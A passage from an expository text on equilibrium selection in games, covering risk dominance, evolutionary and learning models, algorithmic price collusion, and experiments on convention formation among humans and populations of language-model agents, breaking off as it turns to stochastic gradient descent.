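The folk theorem generalises this example. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some pattern of play produces them on average, and individually rational if they give each player more than that player could secure alone, which here is 1 per round. The theorem holds even for subgame perfect equilibria, in which threats are credible because carrying them out is itself equilibrium behaviour. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016),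 in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches".

### Two thresholds for cooperation

Against a grim partner, a player who cooperates gets 3 in every round, while one who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, defecting averages 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ per round. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so grim is an equilibrium when δ ≥ 0.5.

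That calculation assumes the player is certain the partner plays grim. To allow for doubt, Dal Bó and Fréchette apply risk dominance to a smaller game with only two strategies, grim and always defecting. A grim player who meets a defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 afterwards, an average of δ.

| Own strategy | The other plays grim | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 3 | δ |
| Always defect | 5 − 4δ | 1 |

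Against an opponent equally likely to play grim or always defect, grim does better if 3 + δ > (5 − 4δ) + 1, which requires δ > 0.6. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and gives both players a higher payoff, but always defecting is risk-dominant. The payoff from cooperating alone affects only the threshold for risk dominance. If it were −2 instead of 0, grim would still be an equilibrium from δ = 0.5, but it would be risk-dominant only above about 0.71.

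At any δ above 0.5, a player should choose grim if the chance that the partner plays grim exceeds (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This threshold is 50% at δ = 0.6, 20% at 0.75 and 6% at 0.9. In a large population that chooses only between these two strategies, these percentages are also the share of people who must make mistakes to end the convention of defection. At δ = 0.75, ending defection takes mistakes by 20% of people and ending cooperation takes mistakes by 80%, so cooperation is stochastically stable if all mistakes are equally likely. But a repeated game has infinitely many strategies, and adding a third option can reverse which of the other two is selected.

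### Cooperation in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factor. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the pair continued. People played several games in a session, so they could learn from experience. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Game in the session | Cooperation not risk-dominant | Cooperation risk-dominant |
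|---|---|---|
| 1st | 36% | 54% |
| 7th | 16% | 56% |
| 15th | 20% | 63% |

Risk dominance predicts cooperation a little better than the equilibrium threshold does. In the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated where cooperation was not an equilibrium and 49% where it was. That gap is 35 percentage points, compared with 40 when the games are divided by risk dominance. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games.

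But passing the second threshold does not guarantee cooperation. In two sets of experiments with δ = 0.875, cooperation was risk-dominant, yet 86% of people cooperated in one and only about a third in the other. The payoffs explain much of the difference. To favor cooperating, a player had to believe there was at least a 5% chance that the partner was playing grim in the first set, and at least a 35% chance in the second. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that this required belief predicts cooperation well among games where cooperation is risk-dominant, though their data can't separate it from another good predictor, the distance between δ and the second threshold.

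These sessions are too short to test a prediction about the ultralong run. They mostly show which basin of attraction people start in. Between a third and just over half of them cooperated in the first game, so for many the odds of meeting a cooperator were close to even. That may be why a threshold based on even odds works.

Chance experiences also affected cooperation. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had started by cooperating, and 6 points more likely if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that such experiences could lead to very different long-term behaviour when people's beliefs start near the dividing line.

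### When unused threats disappear

*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij 2001) gives an evolutionary model that selects defection however patient the players are. Its players choose finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of internal states according to what the partner does. Always defecting takes one state and grim takes two, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Players care first about their average payoff over the infinite game, and choose the machine with fewer states if two earn the same.

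Suppose everyone plays grim. Nobody defects, so the punishing state is never used. A machine that always cooperates earns the same 3 per round with one state fewer, which makes it the best reply. Once everyone switches to it, the best reply is to always defect, which earns 5. When everyone defects, any other machine either earns less or is more complex, so the population stays there.

The first step doesn't apply to some agreements because they use every state in normal play, for example by opening with a round of punishment. But Volij shows that for each such machine, there is another with the same number of states that plays the same sequence whatever the partner does. This second machine earns just as much, so a population can drift to it by chance, and always defecting is then the best reply.

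In his model, people reply to a sample of last period's choices and can use only machines up to some maximum size. Even without mistakes, everyone eventually defects, whatever the starting point. Bergin and Lipman's objection therefore doesn't apply, because mistake rates can't change which outcome is selected when there is only one. *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag 1993) reaches a related conclusion for the replicator equation, with players who discount the future and lose some payoff for each state their machine has.

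The argument depends on the size of the penalty for complexity relative to the frequency of defectors. As Volij explains, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson had earlier compared machines by their average payoff against the whole population, including a few mutants, and used complexity only to break ties. A grim player then does slightly better than an unconditional cooperator because it punishes mutants that defect. Under that criterion, stable machines cooperate in almost every round. Volij instead lets mutants become so rare that even a tiny penalty for complexity outweighs the benefit of being able to punish them.

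Laboratory data show little sign of the drift that Volij describes. In 16 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette tabulate strategies, at most 8% of people cooperated unconditionally. Where people often cooperated, grim and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, were much more common than unconditional cooperation.

### How learners divide the gains

If the parties cooperate, they must still choose among agreements that favour different sides. In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) compares two evolutionary models of this choice. In his 1993 bargaining model, people from two classes meet in pairs and each demands a share of a fixed amount. They get what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. When mistakes are rare, the surviving convention is close to the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product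 of the two classes' utilities.

An example shows why the product matters. Suppose the two classes divide 100. People in class 1 have utility proportional to the money they get, while people in class 2 are risk-averse, with utility equal to its square root. By convention, class 1 gets 60 and class 2 gets 40. If a few people in class 2 mistakenly demand 41, someone in class 1 can keep asking for 60 and sometimes get nothing, or ask for 59 and always get it. Asking for 59 is better once more than 1/60 of class 2 (about 1.7%) demands 41.

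If people in class 1 mistakenly demand 61 instead, class 2 gives in once more than 1 − √(39/40), or 1.3%, of class 1 do so. Class 2 concedes after fewer mistakes than class 1 does, so the convention tends to shift in favour of class 1. Near 67 for class 1 and 33 for class 2, each side concedes once 1.5% of the other side make such mistakes, and this division also maximises the product. Class 2 gets a smaller share than it would if its members were less cautious.

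In Young's model of conventional contracts, as in the one by Hwang and colleagues, people deal with each other only if they name the same contract or set of rules. In Young's example of property in marriage, sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the spouse, while joint ownership is worth 3 to each. Sole ownership ends if a quarter of the owners' class make mistakes, the same share of the rich that had to err to end the unequal contract. Joint ownership gives way to sole ownership if three-eighths of a class make mistakes.

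Young's tree method confirms that joint ownership survives. It would survive at any payoff above √5 (about 2.24) for each class, even though sole ownership yields 6 in total. Unequal conventions are easier to overturn because the class that gets the least from a convention needs the least encouragement to try another.

More generally, Young proves that the selected contract is efficient, meaning that no other contract is better for everyone, and that it comes close to maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied class. A class's satisfaction is what it gets as a fraction of the most it could get under any available contract. As the grid of possible contracts gets finer, the selected contract approaches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every class the same fraction. In the example with 100 to divide, that solution gives about 62 to class 1 and 38 to class 2.

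The two models differ only when people ask for too little, which still leads to a deal in the bargaining model but not in the contract model, where demands must match exactly. Young takes this as a warning that the result is sensitive to such details, though both models favour the middle of the range. He also argues that groups that deviate together do not change the selection, provided each group is a small part of the population.

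### Learners who test their beliefs

Young's people represent large classes and look only at recent play. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study a fixed set of players who form explicit beliefs about each other's strategies. They extend *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* by Yang and Wu (2025), which covers one-shot games, to games whose situation changes with play. In a repeated game, the situation is simply the recent history. Learning proceeds in long blocks of rounds called epochs:

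1. **Play.** Each player holds a belief about how the others act in every situation, and plays a smooth best reply to it, which is a form of logit choice. Nobody changes strategy during the epoch.
2. **Test.** At the end of the epoch, each player decides at random whether to run a statistical test of whether the belief is close to what the others actually did.
3. **Resample.** If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random.
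4. **Explore.** If the belief passes, the player still draws a new one with probability ξ^*f*(*V*). Here *V* is the total discounted payoff that the player expects, *f* is an increasing function with positive values, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1.

Players then switch to the smooth best reply to their current belief. Because ξ is below 1, a higher *f*(*V*) means less exploration, so satisfied players rarely change their beliefs. As ξ approaches zero, exploration vanishes, and epochs must be long enough that test errors are even rarer than exploration.

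Wang and Wu call a state consistent if every player's belief is approximately right, and they show that all consistent states are approximate equilibria. Their main theorem is that the stochastically stable states are the consistent ones that maximise the smallest *f*(*V*) among the players.

The least satisfied player is the most likely to explore, so the resistance of leaving a consistent state is the smallest *f*(*V*) there. One player's exploration can be enough to reach any other consistent state. If that player draws a belief that leads to very different behaviour, everyone's beliefs fail the next test and everyone draws new ones, which may happen to be right. The resistance of leaving a state is therefore the same for every destination, so the state that is hardest to leave has the lowest tree total.

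Suppose one agreement is worth 9 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and another is worth 4 to each. If both players have *f*(*V*) = *V*, player 2 abandons (9, 3) with a probability of order ξ³, while the players abandon (4, 4) with a probability of order ξ⁴, so the equal agreement survives. If player 1 instead has *f*(*V*) = *V*/3, both players have a transformed value of 3 at (9, 3), but player 1's is only 4/3 at (4, 4). Player 1 therefore keeps disrupting (4, 4) until (9, 3) replaces it.

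Dividing by any number above 4/3 would be enough, so being hard to please is an advantage here. If player 2's *f* is also divided by three, the smallest values become 1 and 4/3, and (4, 4) survives again. The theorem takes each player's *f* as given and does not cover which function the players would choose if they could.

Other learning rules choose differently between the same two agreements. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let players signal only whether they are content, and favour the equilibrium that all of them endorse most often. The probability that everyone is content is a product of individual probabilities, so the exponents add up, and the total payoff determines the result. (With a logarithmic transformation, the product of the payoffs does.)

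| Learning rule | What decides | At (9, 3) | At (4, 4) | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wu, same *f* for both | Smallest *f*(*V*) | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Wang and Wu, player 1's *f* divided by three | Smallest *f*(*V*) | 3 | 1.33 | (9, 3) |
| Young's contracts | Share of mistakes needed to leave | 0.43 | 0.31 | (9, 3) |
| Kiremitci and colleagues | Total payoff | 12 | 8 | (9, 3) |

Young's rule favours (9, 3) because player 1 would lose more than half of 9 by moving to (4, 4), while player 2 would lose only a quarter of 4 by moving from (4, 4) to (9, 3). The rule compares each player's payoffs only with that player's own alternatives. Using a common *f* means comparing one player's payoff directly with another's, so the result depends on the units used for the payoffs.

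Unlike risk dominance, Wang and Wu's criterion doesn't depend on the payoffs from failed coordination. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if players observe each other's actions perfectly and the theorem's assumptions hold, a common *f* should select mutual cooperation at any δ above 0.5, even if δ is below the second threshold of 0.6. In the laboratory, however, people seldom cooperated when cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant.

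### Longer memory and collusion

Wang and Wu apply their theorem to repeated games by letting players condition their actions on the last *L* public signals. They prove that increasing *L* never lowers the smallest transformed value at the selected outcome, if the other learning parameters stay the same. Players who remember *L* + 1 signals can ignore the oldest one, so every earlier agreement is still possible, and there may be better ones. The guarantee covers only the smallest transformed value, so a player whose value was higher may end up worse off.

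Their main application is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, each chooses a whole number of units from 0 to 6, and the price is 12 minus total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, they would share the monopoly profit and earn 18 each. A firm that cheats by producing 4 while the other produces 3 earns 20.

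The firms can deter cheating by returning to the competitive output for two rounds after any violation. A firm that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so cheating is unprofitable if 2δ + 2δ² > 2, or δ > 0.62. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, but both firms earn less from it, so with a common *f* it is not stochastically stable.

Wang and Wu prove in general that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive if the firms remember enough signals, are patient enough and observe output accurately enough, and if the learning parameters suit the game. The result also requires that the one-shot game have a strict equilibrium and that some other combination of outputs give every firm more profit than that equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount, which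 in this example is the monopoly profit.

Wang and Wu call an outcome collusive if the firm with the lowest profit earns more than the smallest profit in the competitive equilibrium. When firms' costs differ, an outcome can meet this definition even if a low-cost firm earns less than it would under competition.

Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, but their theorem describes the limit as exploration becomes rare and doesn't bound how long the firms take to start colluding. Suppose the example had only two agreements, competing and sharing the monopoly, and *f* were proportional to profit. For the firms to spend 100 times as long colluding as competing, ξ would have to be so small that leaving competition would take about 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, epochs, ignoring constants. If *f* were instead 1 at the competitive profit and 3 at the monopoly profit, the wait would be about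 10 epochs. Wang and Wu emphasise that their firms collude without explicitly aiming to maximise joint profit, but a designer who wanted them to collude quickly would have to make them dissatisfied with competitive profits in particular.

### Pricing algorithms

Economists had already seen something like collusion in simulations, the best-known of which were published by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello in 2020. The simulated sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is, given the recent history, and tries random prices less and less often. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level.

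Critics objected that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and that the results depended on design details. Some also argued that high prices don't necessarily reflect a threat of punishment. An algorithm that stops experimenting too early may never discover that undercutting its rival would be more profitable.

This last objection doesn't apply to Wang and Wu's theorem, because the learning process it describes selects approximate equilibria, in which no firm could gain much by changing its strategy. But their learners resemble real pricing software less than Q-learning does. They require information about how profits depend on every firm's output, whereas a Q-learner uses only its own realised profits. They also have to start and end their epochs together, and restart the game repeatedly to collect data.

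Wang and Wu acknowledge these limits and add that the number of situations grows quickly with memory. In the two-firm example with perfect observation, each round has 49 possible pairs of outputs, so there are 2,451 possible histories of up to two rounds. A new belief that a firm draws at random is consistent only if it is approximately right about the rival in all of these histories.

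## Experiments on convention formation with people and language models

The theory assumes that people respond to recent play, rarely make mistakes, and make them independently of one another. Laboratory experiments have tested these assumptions on people. More recently, researchers have run coordination games with groups of AI agents, whose learning rule they can measure directly.

### What people do

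People who know all the payoffs don't necessarily reach the best equilibrium. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort level from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, but level 7 pays each student $1.30 and level 1 only 70 cents. In all seven groups the lowest effort fell to 1, and by the last round 72% of students chose level 1. But when students played in fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs reached level 7.

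Group size matters because one cautious person is enough to lower everyone's earnings. Suppose everyone is choosing between two neighbouring levels. The higher one costs 10 cents more and earns 20 cents more if all the others choose it too. In a pair, the higher level is worth choosing if the other person is more than 50% likely to choose it. In a group of 15, all 14 others have to choose it, so if they choose independently, each must be more than 95% likely to do so.

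The experiment tests the assumption that people adjust to recent play, and these students did. It doesn't separate the effect of the starting point from that of stochastic stability, because both favour level 1 in a large group. The students' first choices were already spread out, so the decline toward level 1 could begin without rare mistakes.

Mäs and Nax measured mistakes in *A Behavioral Study of "Noise" in Coordination Games* (2016), using people who played with their neighbours on a network. About 96% of decisions were best replies to the neighbours' latest choices. The other 4% were mistakes, and people made them less often when they stood to lose more of their payoff. This is evidence against models in which all mistakes are equally likely, and it favours rules such as logit choice. Lim and Neary found the same pattern in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*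 (2016), where two groups in a larger population preferred different actions.

Mäs and Nax found little sign that deviations clustered in time or among neighbours, so it seems fair to assume that people in a laboratory deviate independently, although some deviated more often than others. At a fixed error rate of 4%, the 12 players in the running example would take about 15,600 periods to leave A, so these sessions, like those on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, are too short to test the long-run prediction.

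Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). Members of online groups of 20 to 30 people met in random pairs and earned money when both gave the same name to a photographed face. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers' confederates began to insist on another. Minorities of about 25% or more changed the convention, and smaller ones failed.

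Both names earned the same reward, so a person who knew what the whole group was doing would switch only if more than half used the new one. But people in the experiment saw only their own partners' choices. Suppose each person uses whichever name was more common among their last 12 partners, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. In a very large group, a committed minority of about 24% is enough to change the convention, because a few people meet committed members often enough to switch, which makes the new name more common for everyone else. If people remember only five partners, about 17% is enough. Ordinary mistakes are less effective than committed people, since someone who makes a mistake soon returns to the best reply.

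### The naming game with language models

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and the text it receives is called a prompt. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used such models in place of people in a naming game like Centola's. Their standard group had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and ten letters to choose from. Each step of the game goes as follows:

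1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives a prompt with the rules, the letters in random order, and a record of its last five encounters. The record lists both players' choices and the points earned.
3. The agents choose letters at the same time. They gain 100 points each if the letters match and lose 50 each if they don't.
4. The program adds the encounter to both records and drops the oldest one.

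The records start empty. The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a larger group, so it includes no reward for agreement across the whole population.

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested groups of agents running three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, the agents in a group settled on a single shared letter. Three of the models did so within 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

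Some letters became the convention much more often than others, although all had the same payoff and none was risk-dominant. If agents had treated the letters alike, each would have been equally likely to become the convention. In some cases the agents favoured a letter from the start, and groups that could use the whole alphabet always settled on A. In other cases the bias appeared only after agents had interacted.

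Llama 3.1 shows how this happens with the letters M and Q. An agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In its second encounter, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch. The bias appeared in the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M, its latest partner's letter, 84.8% of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q, now its latest partner's letter, only 45.1% of the time. This preference makes M more common, so later agents see it succeed more often.

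Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed minorities to groups that had already agreed on a convention. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. However, the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters, while the others remembered five. Letters that were more likely to win when a group started without a convention were also harder to displace.

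Some Llama 3.1 groups moved from the weaker letter to the stronger one without needing a minority to push them. Both letters are strict equilibria, so players who made best replies would not leave either one without mistakes. The models' learning rule is therefore not simply a noisy version of best reply.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They point to a rule in the simulation code that shortens an agent's list of words after a match, which makes further matches on the same word more likely. They also argue that the models' training data may have covered coordination games, and that the models may be repeating the known result.

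To test the second point, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked each about it ten times. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one choice.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the word-list rule as a standard part of the naming game. They add that agreement within pairs can hinder agreement in the whole group, because different pairs first agree on different words. A later study by the same three researchers answers the objection better, because its agents nearly always agree even though they have only a record of recent encounters and no word list to reduce.

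Flint Ashery and colleagues address data leakage by arguing that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which of several equivalent letters will win. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. The models recommended sticking with the first letter that worked, which would have kept the group from reaching agreement. The researchers also argue that a group following a memorised script would not give up its convention to a minority.

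The last argument, from tipping, rules out only that a model memorised which letter to settle on. The model could still have learned a strategy from its training data, such as keeping a letter after a match and copying the partner after a mismatch. This is close to what Llama 3.1 did in its second encounter. Agents who follow this rule eventually adopt the letter of any committed minority, because the committed agents convert others and never change their own letter. The spontaneous switches in Llama 3.1 are harder to explain by either kind of memorisation.

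For stochastic stability, a learning rule matters more than its origin. People also bring experience of coordination to the laboratory, and Barrie and Törnberg mention evidence that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium. But data leakage weakens claims that the agents invented conventions or can stand in for people.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that the details of the prompt can also mislead. He ran naming games with 12 open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and 10 formed conventions. Six did so within 50 encounters, the earliest point at which his test could detect agreement. In the five cases with full records, both agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 encounters. The classic naming game, which uses simple simulated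 agents without a language model, took a median of 2,076 encounters to reach agreement.

All the agents had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, those five models took 75 to 129 encounters but still all settled on the same name. So the agents did have to negotiate, but they shared a preference for a particular name before they met. He also reports the same finding when pairs earned points for *mismatching*, where agents who form a convention are not responding to their incentives.

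### Comparison with people

None of the 12 models matched the human tipping point, which Bin Tareaf places between 21% and 25%. Two switched conventions with a minority of 20%, and five switched only with minorities of 30% or 40%. Two kept their convention with every minority he tried, up to 40%. Two never formed a convention, and he didn't run the minority test on the remaining model.

The agents resembled people more at the start of a game than at the end. In a public-goods game, players contribute to a common fund that benefits the whole group, and human contributions usually fall over time. First-round contributions were close to the human level in eight of the 11 models with enough data. By the tenth round, none were close, and most models were contributing more than they had at the start. These were small models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current systems. But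 they are a reason for caution about using such populations to predict how human conventions change, which is what matters for selection.

### When agreement is a matter of chance

A group can reach agreement even if nothing favours any option. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, models agents who each hold a probability for every label. A speaker draws one label from its probabilities, and a listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label. Even if everyone starts undecided, the speaker must name a label, which makes the listener more likely to repeat it. The effects of these random draws accumulate until one label takes over. If speakers could transmit their full probabilities, a group that started undecided would stay undecided.

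Now suppose there are two labels, and a slight bias multiplies the odds that a speaker names the first by e^*h*. If *N* agents send *m* labels per message, the first label wins with probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−*mNh*/α)).

With *m* = 1, *h* = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the favoured label wins about 60% of the time in a group of 8 and more than 99% of the time in a group of 100. Tanaka found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat". Groups of 8 chose different labels from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

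Without a bias, larger groups also take longer to agree. The number of encounters needed grows with the square of the group size, and Tanaka approximately confirmed this in GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. His agents earned no reward for matching, which may be why group size slowed them more than it did in the earlier naming games.

This chance drift determines which convention forms first, as the early samples did in adaptive play without mistakes. It doesn't determine how much time a group would spend at each convention if it could switch between conventions many times.

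### Group size and groups that never agree

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied larger groups by measuring the models' learning rules in advance. With two words to choose from and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different records. For each record, they extracted the probability that the model would choose each word, so they could then simulate thousands of agents without calling the model again.

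Researchers tested 11 word pairs on four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen an agent's initial preference, reverse it, or create one where there was none. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", agents from all four models started with nearly identical preferences, yet two models settled on "her" and two on "his".

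As groups grew, the same word won more often, until it won every run that reached agreement. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In a very large group, chance averages out, so every run that starts with empty records follows the same path to the convention whose basin of attraction contains that starting point. The starting point and the learning rule therefore select the convention without any need for rare mistakes.

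Large groups of Llama models never agreed on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For these pairs, the learning rule does not keep a group at either convention, so the group stays in a changing mixture of both words. The theory would have to include that mixture among the outcomes that could be selected, as it does for games in which learners may never settle.

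### Who meets whom

The shape of the network can change these results. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents with the same measured learning rules on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 members. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In groups of 10,000 where any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in every run, but when each agent had four fixed contacts, "he" won 95% of runs.

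Earlier results on circles and grids showed that agents leave an established convention faster when they interact locally. But agents with no convention yet usually took longer to agree on sparse networks. Neighbours form local agreements that conflict with those elsewhere, so limiting each agent to four fixed contacts made agreement take up to 12 times as long in three of the models, though Llama did not follow this pattern.

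Yet the same local agreements helped Llama with "old" and "young". On the two networks where most agents had only four or five contacts, every run reached agreement. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's contacts before each encounter, agreement disappeared again, so it depended on meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. Runs with "less" and "more" stayed mixed in almost every case. In human experiments, by contrast, groups in which everyone could meet reached a shared convention, while groups on random networks with four contacts per person did not.

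Local contact generally made established conventions easier to overturn, in line with the earlier theory. The table gives the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn a convention in groups of 10,000. The strong convention is the one that usually wins when any agent can meet any other.

| Model | Convention to overturn | Everyone can meet | Four contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|
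| GPT-4o | Strong | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ | Strong | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| QwQ | Weak | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Strong | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Weak | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A minority's position in the network mattered more than its size. On the most unequal network, a minority of the best-connected agents had to make up a median of 3% of the population, compared with 16% for randomly placed agents and 35% for the least connected.

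### Stag hunts between language models

Letter-matching games can't show whether agents prefer safety or a higher payoff, because every convention has the same payoff. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models play stag hunts instead. Hunting hare always had a payoff of 2. Hunting stag had a payoff of 4 if enough players did it, and 0 otherwise. The agents moved in turn and saw the earlier choices, but the researchers secretly reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them.

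In groups of five that needed at least three stag hunters to succeed, most agents kept choosing stag even when the researchers reversed some agents' choices. The choices agents made before any reversal met the threshold in 97% of rounds when the researchers reversed one agent's choices, and in 78% when they reversed four agents' choices. With four reversed, the groups actually succeeded in 12% of rounds, mainly because the reversals had changed stag choices to hare.

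This result is only weak evidence of a preference for the better equilibrium, because the even-odds test also favours stag in that version of the game. If each of the other four players is equally likely to choose stag or hare, at least two of them choose stag with probability 11/16. Stag is then worth 2.75 on average, compared with 2 for hare. The games also lasted at most four rounds.

Liu, Riemer and colleagues report in *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* that language models playing repeated games without help often coordinate on equilibria with low total payoffs. The researchers trained a separate controller to intervene, but it worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

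### Learners who share their errors

Like the learners in Young's adaptive play, language-model agents respond to a short record of recent encounters and choose partly at random, and most of their conventions persist once everyone follows them. The two differ mainly in what they respond to and in how their errors are related.

In the theory, learners respond to payoffs and ignore an action's name or position, but language models respond to both, so their behaviour can't always be predicted from payoffs alone. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Another model stopped forming conventions at all when the agents' character descriptions were presented as a table instead of a sentence.

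The agents in these naming-game populations also all run on copies of the same model, so they share any slight preference it has for one word. Unlike individual quirks in a human group, which partly cancel out as the group grows, a shared preference persists, so even a tiny one determines the outcome in a large population.

Counting mistakes would also be a poor guide to which convention lasts if agents made their mistakes together. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues and Passaro and colleagues, each agent's random draw is independent by design, but in practice a change to a common prompt could make every copy of a model make a mistake at once. With independent mistakes at a rate of 1%, the 12 players in the running example take millions of periods to leave A and far longer to leave B. If an event also made all 12 switch to the other action once every 10,000 periods, the group would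 leave either convention after about 10,000 periods and spend half its time at each, even though leaving B takes more independent mistakes.

Mixing different models in one population might restore some independence, but how much would depend on how similar separately trained models are.

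## Gradient training as a noisy learning process

Training a neural network combines steady adjustment with random errors, so it may favour some outcomes over others, as a population with rare mistakes does. A network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters *x*. The loss *f*(*x*) measures how badly the network does on average across its training examples, and the gradient ∇*f*(*x*) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training repeatedly moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

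### The update rule, term by term

Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through every example, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, the minibatch. Each step is

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − η(∇*f*(*x*ₙ) + *Z*ₙ),

where the step size η, also known as the learning rate, controls how far the parameters move. *Z*ₙ is the error in the estimated gradient, and its average is zero.

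A network with one parameter *w* and two training examples shows where the error comes from. Let the loss be ½(*w* − 1)² on one example and ½(*w* + 1)² on the other. The average gradient is *w*, but the gradient from a minibatch of one example is *w* − 1 or *w* + 1. At *w* = 0 the average gradient is zero, yet every step moves *w* by the learning rate η in one direction or the other.

We can now match SGD with the theory of rare mistakes:

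| Learning with mistakes | Training by SGD |
|---|---|
| State of the population | The full list of parameters |
| Best reply | A step down the exact gradient |
| Convention | A connected set of points where the gradient is zero |
| Mistake | The error in a minibatch's gradient |
| Mistake probability ε | e^(−1/η), which shrinks as the step size does |
| Lowest total resistance of a tree | Energy |

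A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. It can be a minimum (the bottom of a valley), a hilltop, or a saddle, such as the pass between two valleys. Only minima closely resemble conventions, because gradient descent returns to them after a small push. A saddle is more like the mixed equilibrium at the threshold of 0.6, because even the slightest push can lead away from it.

Players in a game rarely make mistakes, whereas SGD makes a small error at nearly every step, and most of these errors cancel out. In rare cases, a long run of errors happens to push the parameters uphill and into another basin.

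### Where SGD spends its time

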